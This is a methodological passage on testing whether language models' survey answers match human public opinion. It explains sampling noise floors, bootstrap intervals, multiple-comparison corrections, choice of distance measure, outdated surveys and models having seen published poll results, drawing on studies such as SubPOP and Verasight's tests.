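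### Controls to run before reporting a gap

Shuffling the options is the easiest control. Four unordered options have only 24 possible orders, so all of them can be run. A scale from "a great deal" to "not at all" makes sense only forwards or backwards, so two orders are enough, along with a separate test that replaces the option letters with numbers or full text. The average across orders is the figure to compare with the survey. It should be reported with the spread across orders, because a model whose answer changes with the order has no settled answer.

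Each question also needs several wordings, including one that reverses the statement. A model that agrees both that taxes are too high and that they are not is acquiescing, or agreeing regardless of what the statement says. The survey respondents answered only the original wording, so only the model's answers to that wording can be used to measure the gap between the model and the respondents. The other wordings test whether the model's answers are stable.

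Before seeing any results, researchers should choose a main elicitation method that fits the claim, and they should repeat the test with at least one other method. They should also record the exact model version, the date and the temperature. If the model's sampled replies are closest to Democrats' survey answers but its token probabilities are closest to Republicans', the result depends on the method and does not yet show which group the model is closest to.

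A uniform-answer baseline requires no further queries to the model. The researcher scores an even split across the answer options against each group's survey answers, then reports how much closer or further the model's answers are. If the model matches a group no better than the even split does, the researcher should not report that group as well represented.

For the free-text check, the researcher asks the model some of the questions without answer options, as a user might, and has people code some of the replies by hand. Refusals and answers that set out both sides need separate categories, because forcing them onto the scale would recreate the problem with letter answers. If the written replies take a different side from the multiple-choice answers, the written replies are better evidence of what users will see.

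## Separating a real gap from sampling noise

Even when a model's answers are stable, the human percentages they are compared with are estimates. If Pew had drawn a different random sample in the same week, it would have published slightly different figures, which would have changed every gap with the model's answers. A model that matched the population exactly would therefore still differ slightly from the survey.

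### The precision of one percentage

Suppose a share *p* of the population holds some opinion, and a pollster questions *n* people drawn at random. The percentage found varies from sample to sample, and statisticians call its typical deviation from *p* the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and about 95 per cent of samples fall within that distance of the true figure. It is largest when opinion splits 50/50, and pollsters normally publish the margin for that case. For the 3,488 respondents in Pew's Wave 195, the formula gives a standard error of 0.85 percentage points at a 50/50 split and a margin of error of ±1.66 points.

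Pew Research Center reports ±1.8 because its margins account for weighting, which makes an estimate less precise by counting some respondents more than others. The design effect is the factor by which the weights and the sample design raise the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Here it is (1.8 / 1.66)², or about 1.18. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 2,960, which means Wave 195 is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of that size.

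A common approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, works out the effective sample size from the weights alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the earlier example of 40 men with weights of 1.25 and 60 women with weights of 0.83, the effective sample size is 96, so weighting reduces the sample by the equivalent of four people. If only 10 men and 90 women had responded, each man would need a weight of 5, and the effective sample size would fall to 36.

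The table repeats the Wave 195 calculation for several groups. The respondent counts and published margins come from Pew, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Group | Respondents | Margin without weighting | Published margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,488 | 1.66 | 1.8 | 1.18 | 2,960 |
| Republicans and leaners | 1,513 | 2.52 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 1,230 |
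| Democrats and leaners | 1,826 | 2.29 | 2.6 | 1.29 | 1,420 |
| Chatbot users | 1,919 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1,540 |

The last two columns are approximate because Pew rounds its margins. A published margin of 1.8 could be anything from 1.75 to 1.85, which allows a design effect between 1.11 and 1.24 for the full sample. A single design effect of 1.24 would reproduce all seven margins that Pew gives for this wave, so the differences between the rows may come only from rounding. The effective size of the full sample may then be nearer 2,800.

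Many groups in bias studies are much smaller than these. A group of 150 people with a design effect of 1.2 has an effective sample of 125 and a margin of error of nearly ±9 percentage points. If 50 per cent of that group supports a policy in the survey and a model's estimate is 57 per cent, sampling error alone could explain the difference.

### The gap that a perfect model would show

Imagine a model that gives exactly the population's share on a two-option question. Its measured gap is then the survey's own error with the sign removed. Survey errors follow a bell curve closely enough that the average size of this gap is

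$$E\,|\hat{p} - p| \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; SE \approx 0.8\, SE$$

This noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The table gives the floor in percentage points for a two-option question split 50/50 and a four-option question split 40/30/20/10. For the four-option question, the floor depends on the distance measure. The Wasserstein distances are divided by their largest possible value, as in OpinionQA.

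| Effective sample | Two options | Four options, total variation | Four options, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 125 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,230 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2,960 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the floor set by sampling noise. If the survey is 4 points too high on one question and 4 points too low on another, the errors average to zero, but a perfect model's distances from the survey average to 4, because a distance can't be negative. Adding 500 more questions only makes the average a more precise estimate of the floor. The floor is higher for smaller samples, so a model that represents two groups equally well will appear to represent the one with the smaller sample worse. With effective samples of 100 and 2,960, a perfect model would appear to be 4.0 points from the first group and 0.7 from the second, on average.

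Subtracting the floor from the measured gap corrects too much when the real gap is large. If a model is 10 points off and the standard error is 5, the measured gap averages 10.1, because the survey's errors lengthen the gap about as often as they shorten it. Subtracting the floor of 4 would leave 6.1. In general, the real gap lies, on average, between the measured gap minus the floor and the measured gap.

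Squared distances allow an exact correction for sampling noise, because the expected squared gap is the real squared gap plus the sampling variance. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this variance when scoring models against small groups in weekly polls. It also converts a model's error into the size of the random sample that would have the same error. If *V* is the variance of one respondent's answer, averaged over the questions, a random sample of *r* people has a mean squared error of *V*/*r*. A model with a mean squared error of *G* is therefore "worth" *V*/*G* people.

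$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

respondents. Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, the sixteen models they tested were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, the range was 7 to 49.

On an evenly divided question, a sample of 23 people has a standard error of about 10 points, so the best model's typical error on the older surveys is also about 10 points. The floor of 0.7 points for a full Pew wave is negligible by comparison. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between a model and the whole American public, but it is a plausible explanation when a study examines small groups or compares models with close scores.

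### SubPOP and its human lower bound

The distance between a model's answers and a survey's is hard to interpret without a reference point at each end of the scale. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) provides both for OpinionQA: the distance for an even split across the options and the distance that sampling error alone would produce.

The researchers wanted to train models to predict how groups answer surveys. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from waves of the American Trends Panel that OpinionQA does not use. They tested the trained models on the roughly 500 OpinionQA questions that divide groups most, and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They had four open base models answer as each of 22 groups, and read the answers from the probabilities of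 the option letters. Training adjusted the models to bring those probabilities closer to each group's weighted survey answers.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the groups' answers, before and after training. The "prompted" columns use the most successful of OpinionQA's three prompt styles, which presents the survey question with its answer filled in.

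| Model | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| *Even split* | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| *Human lower bound* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

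Suh and colleagues calculate the lower bound with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by repeatedly drawing from the existing one. From a group of 400 people, for example, they draw 400 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep each person's survey weights and all their answers together, including answers from different waves. They then recompute the group's weighted answers to every question, measure how far each has moved from the original, and average over the questions. They do this 1,000 times. The mean of the 1,000 averages is the lower bound, and the range containing the middle 95 per cent of them shows how much it varies.

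Llama 2 7B's prompted score of 0.173 is hardly better than an even split, though without the two reference points a reader might take it for a moderate error. Llama 3 70B covers 27 per cent of the distance from an even split to the lower bound when prompted, and 57 per cent after training. The trained model's score of 0.094 is still three times the bound, so its average error cannot be mostly sampling noise. The researchers estimate from the trend in their results that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much training data to reach 0.07.

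"Lower bound" is a slightly misleading name. A model that matched the population perfectly would score about 0.031 on average, but one that had learned the survey's published figures could score lower by reproducing the sample's errors.

The bound also differs greatly between groups. The next table lists the bound for six groups, along with the trained Llama 2 7B's score on OpinionQA and the range that should contain the real average gap.

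| Group | Lower bound | Measured distance | Range for the real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.085–0.097 |
| Republican | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.086–0.105 |
| Black | 0.031 | 0.102 | 0.071–0.102 |
| Hispanic | 0.044 | 0.102 | 0.058–0.102 |
| Jewish | 0.058 | 0.124 | 0.066–0.124 |
| Muslim | 0.089 | 0.159 | 0.070–0.159 |

The model may well represent Muslims worse than white Americans, but these data aren't enough to establish it. The measured distance from the model is much larger for Muslims, but they made up 0.7 per cent of one typical wave, and the plausible range for their real gap contains the whole range for white respondents.

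The floor depends on more than group size. In the same wave, Hispanic respondents made up 15.2 per cent of the total and Black respondents 9.6 per cent, yet the floor is higher for Hispanic respondents. More uneven weights among Hispanic respondents would explain this, since uneven weights raise the design effect.

The floor also affects how equally training seems to have helped different groups. Training cut the measured distance by 45 per cent for white respondents but only 21 per cent for Muslims. Suh and colleagues divide the improvement by the distance above the floor, the only part a model could remove without copying the sample's errors. Measured this way, the improvements are 48 and 38 per cent.

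### Findings that noise can create

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), a study of people with unusual combinations of traits, came close to reporting a false result for this reason. It had eight models predict the answers of groups defined by one, two or three traits, such as Black Republicans. It then compared the predictions with the real answers of every such group that had at least 20 respondents in a wave, using the same 15 waves of Pew data as OpinionQA.

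The model's higher raw error on rare combinations of traits appears to come from sampling noise. Among groups of at least 100 people, where noise is small, the correlation between a combination's rarity and the model's error is practically zero. The raw errors were consistent with earlier work suggesting that models do worst on people who defy stereotypes. Republican atheists, one of the rarest combinations, had an average total variation distance of 0.277. But Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated that sampling noise alone would produce 0.099 for groups of that size. Subtracting it leaves 0.178, which is below the error for a typical combination. This comparison is not decisive by itself because subtraction removes too much.

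Their noise floor rises quickly as traits are added. They split each group at random into halves and measured the distance between the halves, which averaged 0.079 for one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The error of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also rose, from 0.212 to 0.238 to 0.269. A researcher who looked only at the model's error would have concluded that extra traits make its predictions worse.

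It is harder to tell whether any real increase remains, because comparing halves overstates the noise floor. Each half has only half the respondents, and both contain sampling error, so the distance between them is about twice the distance between the full sample and the population. With floors of roughly 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, a small real increase in the model's error is still possible. Split-half floors also aren't directly comparable with floors like SubPOP's, which come from resamples of the full group.

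The noise floor can be a large fraction of the score for guessing. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), uniform guessing scores a Wasserstein distance of about 0.2, and resampled human answers, which set the floor, score about 0.1. A model that scored 0.12 would be only 40 per cent better than guessing, but it would have achieved about 80 per cent of the possible improvement. On OpinionQA, by contrast, the floor is about a sixth of the even-split score.

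Whether the gap exceeds sampling noise can also depend on how the model is configured. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares the answers of many model configurations with human answers to two psychological scales. On a scale about gut feelings toward European and African Americans, the distance between halves of the human data was 0.03, with a 95 per cent range of 0.01 to 0.05. The models' distance from the human data averaged 0.07, and the central 95 per cent of configurations ran from 0.03 to 0.12. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could report that the model was indistinguishable from people or that its distance from them was four times the distance between the human halves.

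Sampling noise also makes human populations look more different than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates that about a fifth of the variance between societies' average answers comes from which people happened to be surveyed. Against the raw survey data, a model that reproduced the real differences would seem to understate them, so the study removes this noise from the human figures before measuring how much the models understate cultural variation.

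Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of model bias report the uncertainty in their human figures. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend making noise floors a default, which suggests they are not one yet. They also point out that earlier reports of a penalty for unusual combinations rely on the rare groups where uncorrected noise is greatest.

### What a significance test adds

One can test, question by question, whether the model and the group could have the same distribution of answers, instead of measuring the distance between them. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) argue for this approach in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, reasoning that nobody can tell whether a distance is large without a baseline.

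The researchers use a permutation test. They pool the human and model answers to a question, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and measure the difference between the sets. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance can produce. If the real difference exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on 498 contentious OpinionQA questions, the test rejected this hypothesis on at least 75 per cent of the questions for every group. A model that matched the human distribution exactly would fail about 25 of the 498 by chance, so there were far more rejections than running many tests alone would produce.

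That is solid evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reproduce these groups' answers, but the percentage of rejected questions is a poor way to compare groups. It makes groups with large samples look badly represented, just as distances do for groups with small samples. Suppose a model's share is known exactly and is 5 percentage points off for each of two groups on a two-option question. A test would detect the error about 17 per cent of the time with an effective sample of 100, and about 94 per cent of the time with 1,230.

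The test also assumes independent, identically distributed answers, which weighted survey answers are not. With a design effect of 1.2, ignoring the weights understates the standard error by about 9 per cent. In a large enough survey, even a difference of 2 points is statistically significant, though few people would call a model biased because of it. A study should give the size of the gap with an interval around it, even if it also runs a test.

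### A bootstrap for the gap

SubPOP's procedure estimates the noise floor. A similar one gives an interval for the gap between a particular model and a group:

1. Draw as many respondents as the survey has, with replacement. Each person keeps their weights and all their answers. If the survey's documentation identifies the strata, meaning the separate lists or categories from which the pollster sampled, draw within each one.
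2. If the claim goes beyond the questions in the test, draw the questions with replacement too. Keep questions from the same set together, such as ratings of ten politicians on one scale.
3. Draw the model's replies to each question with replacement, or draw from several complete runs. If the model distribution comes from exact token probabilities, there is nothing to redraw at this step.
4. Recalculate the weighted human percentages, the model's percentages and the average distance.
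5. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and use the spread of the results to build the interval.

Keeping each person's answers together matters because the answers are related. If a sample happens to contain too many strict conservatives, its estimates will be off in the same direction on guns, immigration and abortion. Redrawing the answers to each question separately would treat these errors as independent and make the average across questions look more precise than it is.

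The questions need to be redrawn only if the claim extends beyond them. Saying that a model is 12 points from the public on "political questions", rather than on "these 60 questions", treats the 60 as a sample of all the questions a pollster might have asked. Redrawing them can change the interval substantially, because a few questions often account for much of the error. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. They redraw questions when computing their intervals, and for the weekly polls they redraw questions with the same opening words as a group.

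The model's side can contribute more noise than the survey's. For a two-option question on which the population's share is *p* and the model's is *q*, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{q(1-q)}{m}$$

where *m* is the number of replies the researcher collected. With 30 replies and an even split, the model's standard error is 9.1 points, ten times that of a full Pew wave, and a perfect model would show an average gap of about 7 points. With 1,000 replies, the gap would be about 1.5.

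A test can give the same average every time it is repeated and still overstate the gap between the model and the survey, because random variation in the replies raises the average distance by about the same amount in each run. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran one survey wave four times on GPT-4o-mini, the answers to individual questions differed between runs by 0.119 on average, but the overall error varied by less than 0.001. Pooling the runs before measuring the distance reduces the overstatement.

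The bootstrap has a similar flaw near zero. Each resample adds new sampling error to the error already in the survey, so the resampled distances are too large on average. For a perfect model and an effective sample of 100, the measured distance averages 4.0 points, but the resampled distances average 5.6. A researcher can shift the interval down by the average resampled distance minus the original distance. Comparing the measured distance with the noise floor and its 95 per cent range is a simpler way to judge whether there is any gap.

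When a pollster publishes only percentages, a researcher can simulate samples from them, using the effective sample size instead of the number of respondents. The simulation leaves out correlations between one person's answers to different questions, so it works for single questions but makes an average over many questions look too precise. A researcher who assumes no design effect counts some of the survey's noise as model error. Bang and colleagues estimated that Claude Fable 5.2, when given the overall result of a poll question, was worth 163 respondents in predicting subgroups' answers. If the poll had a design effect of 2, the estimate would be 196.

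None of these calculations covers the errors from nonresponse or question wording, which would be the same in every resample.

### Comparing two models on the same survey

Two models can differ in accuracy even when the intervals around their gaps from a survey overlap. Researchers often treat such models as equally good, which is usually too cautious. Suppose a survey puts support for a policy at 53 per cent, while model A's estimate is 56 and model B's is 60. Their gaps are 3 and 7 points. If another sample had put support at 51, the gaps would be 5 and 9. Both gaps depend on the sample, but the difference between them is 4 points each time.

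The solution is to calculate the difference between the two models within each resample and build the interval from those differences. For example, Bang and colleagues used two methods to predict the later answers to 44 questions that a weekly poll repeated. Reusing the earlier poll's result was worth 286 respondents (interval 180 to 486), and letting Claude Fable 5.2 adjust that result was worth 390 (interval 287 to 567). These intervals overlap heavily, but the ratio of the second value to the first is 1.36, and its interval of 1.04 to 2.03 excludes 1, which would mean no improvement.

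Pairing doesn't always make the interval narrower. When two models' estimates fall on opposite sides of the survey figure, an error in that figure makes one model look more accurate and the other less, so the comparison is less certain than the separate intervals suggest. If model A estimates 50 per cent and model B estimates 57, for example, A is closer to a survey figure of 53 but B is closer to one of 55. This case is probably less common, because models tend to err in the same direction. When the best model in the same study missed a share by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

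Comparing one model's distances from two parties involves two separate sampling errors, because the Democrats and Republicans in a survey are different people. With the effective sample sizes in Wave 195, the difference between the parties on an evenly split question has a margin of error of about ±3.8 points. If a model's answer is almost equally far from both parties, sampling error may determine which one appears closer. Studies that count the questions on which a model is closer to Democrats will therefore tend to find a share nearer to 50 per cent than the true one. Counting only strongly partisan questions reduces this problem.

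### Ranking sixty groups

OpinionQA scores each model against 60 groups, so researchers can look for the group a model represents worst. If they test each group against the average at the usual 5 per cent level and no group really differs, about three will still appear to differ by chance. The chance of at least one such false positive would be about 95 per cent if the tests were independent. Comparing every group with every other takes 1,770 tests, which would produce about 89 false positives if no groups really differed.

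Ranking without any formal tests has the same problem. Among 60 groups with identical real gaps and equally precise scores, the best- and worst-ranked groups will typically each be 2.3 standard errors from the average. In practice, small groups have less precise scores, so the groups at both extremes will mostly be small. On a distance measure, the noise floor also pushes small groups toward the bottom.

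The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 60 groups, a result counts only if its *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.0008. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 0.05 × 1/60, the second with 0.05 × 2/60, and so on. The researcher accepts every result up to the last one that is within its limit, and on average no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted results should be false.

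Groups in a survey also overlap, since the same woman may count as over 65, widowed and Catholic. An unusual sample of older widows would affect all three groups' scores. The bootstrap accounts for this overlap if the researcher records every group's rank in each resample. A group's rank is more reliable if the group comes last in 97 per cent of the resamples than if it ranges from 31st to 60th, provided the scores allow for each group's noise floor.

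Small groups call for caution because their scores are less certain. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with the World Values Survey, the interval around a group's score is about 0.30 wide for groups of roughly 10 respondents and less than 0.05 for those with more than 300. To train a model on the worst-represented groups, the study selected a group only when the real distance was very likely to be large.

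By the same standard, OpinionQA's finding that all nine models poorly represented people over 65 holds up well. People over 65 are one of the largest groups, and Suh and colleagues put the group's noise floor at only 0.013, so sampling error does not explain the finding.

The correction applies to models as well as groups. In the poll example, Bang and colleagues tested whether any of six models could improve on the earlier result, and only Claude Fable 5.2's interval excluded 1. If the tests were independent and no model really improved on that result, at least one interval would still exclude 1 about a quarter of the time. Claude Fable 5.2's lower limit of 1.04 is therefore weak evidence that it has a special ability.

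### When distance measures disagree

A gap can be well above sampling noise on one measure and unremarkable on another. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, with a published survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. Each model produced ten simulated populations. The models looked close to the professionals by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most were far off by chi-square divergence, and the ranking of the models changed markedly.

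The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and has an upper limit. The chi-square divergence of a model distribution *P* from a human distribution *Q* is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(P_i - Q_i)^2}{Q_i}$$

The measure has no upper limit. It divides by the human share, so an error on a rare answer counts far more than an error of the same size on a common one. The models in this study gave too much weight to answers that few professionals had chosen.

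The two measures can produce opposite rankings. Suppose, in an invented example, that people split 60/38/2 on a three-option question. The Jensen–Shannon figures use base-2 logarithms, so their maximum is 1.

| Model distribution | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/35/15 | 0.044 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 30/68/2 | 0.068 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The first model is closer to the survey by Jensen–Shannon and total variation, although it gives a fringe answer seven times as often as respondents do. The second is closer by chi-square, although it gets the majority view wrong. Both rankings are valid. Chi-square's heavy penalty for errors on rare answers makes sense in a study of whether models exaggerate extreme opinions, but not in one about the overall balance of opinion.

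The small sample makes the chi-square result hard to interpret. Each of the 20 professionals accounts for 5 percentage points, and the margin of error for an evenly divided question is about ±22 points, a limitation that Giarimpampa and colleagues do not quantify. Suppose a model puts 15 per cent on a rare answer. That answer adds 0.20 to the chi-square divergence if one professional chose it and 0.025 if two did, and if nobody did, the formula divides by zero. An answer that 5 per cent of all such professionals would give has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 20. Some of the models' apparent overuse of rare answers may therefore come from the small number of people surveyed.

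The type of question narrows the choice of measure. Williams and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for answers that form a scale and total variation for those that don't, such as a list of news sources. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance with all options treated as equally far apart. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and calculate the noise floor with that same measure. A Jensen–Shannon score of 0.04 and a chi-square score of 0.86 are not on a common scale, and to interpret either one, the reader needs to know what a second sample of people would have scored.

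## Checking the survey's date and whether the model has seen its results

If a survey were repeated with a new sample in the same week, the results would differ only by chance, but after two years people may also have changed their minds. Resampling the original respondents cannot reveal that change. OpinionQA's answers date from 2017 to 2021, and researchers have used them to test much newer models.

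### When opinion has moved since the survey

In June 2024, 55 per cent of Americans told Gallup that immigration should be reduced. A year later, 30 per cent did. If we treat the question as having two answers, "reduced" and everything else, a model that exactly matched public opinion in June 2025 would be 25 points away from the 2024 survey, and its alignment on OpinionQA's formula would be 0.75. A model whose training data ended in mid-2024 and that still answered "reduced" 55 per cent of the time would get a perfect score, so the comparison would rank the outdated model first.

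Attitudes to artificial intelligence have also changed quickly. Pew found in 2021 that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and in 2023 that 52 per cent were. A model that accurately reproduced the 2023 result would appear to overstate concern by 15 points if it were compared with the 2021 survey.

Opinion on most questions changes much less in a year or two, so an outdated survey has a limited effect on an overall score. If opinion shifts by 20 points on five questions out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average gap between the survey and a model that matches current opinion rises by only 1 point. But if a study finds that a model is most biased on immigration or technology, that result could be due almost entirely to the survey's age.

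One group's opinions can also change while other groups' stay the same. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about how AI will affect patients' health. A model that had learned young adults' earlier views would now seem to represent this group badly.

The right survey date depends on the claim. A researcher needs a current survey to show that a model's answers differ from what the public thinks now, whether the model is biased or just out of date. A survey from around the model's training cut-off, the date of the latest text it learned from, is better for showing that training gave the model a political lean.

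Where a pollster has asked the same question more than once, the researcher can compare the model's answer with each year's result. An answer of 54 per cent on Gallup's immigration question would be 1 point from the 2024 result and 24 points from the 2025 one, which suggests that the model is out of date. But a model biased against immigration could give the same answer, so the researcher needs to check several questions, including some where opinion moved left and some where it moved right.

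Giving the model recent news does not reliably update it. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) gave simulated survey respondents a news summary and got worse results on most questions. The simulated respondents all moved toward the national picture in the summary, and the differences between them shrank.

### When the model has seen the results

Pollsters publish their results and news outlets repeat them, so the results end up in models' training data. A model can then reproduce a percentage without being able to predict what the same people think about anything else.

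Whether the model has seen the results matters most for steered answers, because a published table may contain the exact figure the researcher asks for. Suppose a pollster reports that 85 per cent of Republicans approve of the president. A model that has learned this figure can give it when told to answer as a Republican, and the gap between its answer and the survey will be zero. Default answers are less exposed, since knowing that 42 per cent of the public approves of a president doesn't determine which option a model chooses for itself. The risk is also greater for questions that pollsters ask constantly. Thousands of published polls cover approval of Donald Trump, while many policy questions have been asked once or never.

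The best protection is to use questions whose results did not exist at the training cut-off. The researcher should turn off web search and store the model's answers before the pollster publishes anything. Unpublished questions from an older survey are a reasonable substitute if no press release or news story has mentioned them.

Rewording a question can also reveal that a model is repeating a survey result it has seen. In Pew's 2003 question about Iraq, mentioning casualties cut support from 68 to 43 per cent. A model that answers 68 per cent to both versions is probably repeating the better-known figure. This test needs human answers to both versions, which pollsters can collect by giving each version to a random half of the sample.

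A researcher can ask the model what percentage a pollster found for a given question in a given month. If the model gets dozens of such figures right to the nearest percentage point, it has almost certainly seen them. Wrong answers are less informative, because published results may influence a model that cannot recite them.

The noise floor can also help check whether the model has seen the results. If the floor is 4 points, a model that differed from the survey's results by an average of only 1 point across many questions would be closer to the sample than the population itself is. That would be very hard to explain unless the model had learned that sample's results.

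### Verasight's tests

The longest series of tests comes from Verasight. The company sells surveys of its own human panel, so it has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing. Its reports do include results that favour the simulations, as well as question wordings and prompts.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris 2025) gave OpenAI models descriptions of 1,500 real respondents and had them answer as each one. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns 2025) added voting records and each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff 2026) used new questions submitted by outside researchers. The June 2026 test by Morris, Leff and Enns built 1,000 simulated adults from census records and had GPT-5.4 state the probability of each answer.

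The table gives errors in percentage points, averaged over the answer options. The zoning figure is calculated from the published shares.

| Published | Model | Questions | Low error | High error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 3 | 4 (Trump approval) | 21 (zoning rules) |
| September 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 3 | under 1 (vote for Congress) | 11.3 (immigration) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 52 | 2.5 (restricting Black Lives Matter protests) | 33 (employers' respect for online degrees) |
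| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 16 | 1.8 (vote for Congress) | 12.8 (awareness of US strikes in Venezuela) |

In the June 2026 test, the error on Trump's approval was 2.1 points, about what sampling noise alone would produce in a poll of 1,000 people. The error was large on the strikes in Venezuela, which took place after GPT-5.4's training. This looks like the pattern that exposure to published polls would produce, with smaller errors on familiar questions than on new ones.

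But the questions also differ in how well party predicts the answer. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 per cent of the variation in presidential approval. They gave GPT-5.4 all three for each simulated adult, estimated from about 15,000 Verasight interviews, so it could get approval nearly right without having memorised any polls. The Venezuela question asked how much people had heard about the strikes, which depends less on party. In the same test, the error was 4.6 points on whether military operations against Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money, but 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, even though that proposal is decades old. The difference between 2.1 and 12.8 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of exposure.

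The zoning question in the first test has a similar problem. It asked about limiting local zoning rules as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a debate that Morris treats as newer than the model's cut-off. Among real respondents, 28 per cent wanted to limit the rules, 43 per cent wanted to keep them and 29 per cent didn't know. The simulated shares were 59, 41 and zero per cent. Among real respondents with an opinion, 39 per cent supported limits, so the model's figure was still 20 points too high. The model may have done badly because the debate was new, or because it gave every simulated respondent an opinion on an obscure subject.

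A study by Prolific, an online survey platform that also supplies human respondents, suggests that models are better at giving national figures than at simulating people. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics. Simulating individuals from demographic descriptions tripled the error compared with asking the model for the overall result, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. The model may have memorised published totals, or it may be good at general estimates and poor at playing individuals.

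### National figures that hide errors about the parties

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, used 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, with more than 17,000 respondents. They chose 2021 because it was the last year they were reasonably sure every model's training data covered. About 30 models predicted individual respondents' answers on subjects including abortion, guns, health care and trade.

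Claude 3 Haiku, one of the most accurate models, got 72 per cent of individual answers right. Judging by the study's figures, always choosing the more popular side would have got 57 per cent right, which a model could have done by remembering only the national results. The other 15 percentage points required some knowledge of how different kinds of people answer. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party and used other traits much less accurately.

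The next table shows the median error across the 30 questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash was among the most accurate models for the public as a whole but among the least accurate for each of the two parties. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model puts support 20 points too high among Democrats and 20 points too low among an equal number of Republicans, its estimate for the two groups combined is exactly right. Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats, so a small national error is poor evidence that a model represents both parties accurately.

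In Pew's September 2026 test of simulated respondents, Athena Chapekis, Aaron Smith and colleagues also found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, and another chapter of their report describes exaggerated differences between groups. Pew routinely publishes its results by party and race, so a model that repeated Pew's tables from memory should not have had particular trouble with those groups. Stereotyping explains the pattern better than memory does.

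In Verasight's June 2026 test, however, the simulated parties were too similar. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample, because the model pulled both parties toward an even split. The two studies' results may differ because they collected answers differently. Verasight's test used probabilities generated by GPT-5.4, and models tend to spread these too evenly, while Shor and colleagues scored one predicted answer per person. If a model assigns a 70 per cent chance that a Republican opposes a policy, it may choose "oppose" for nearly every Republican.

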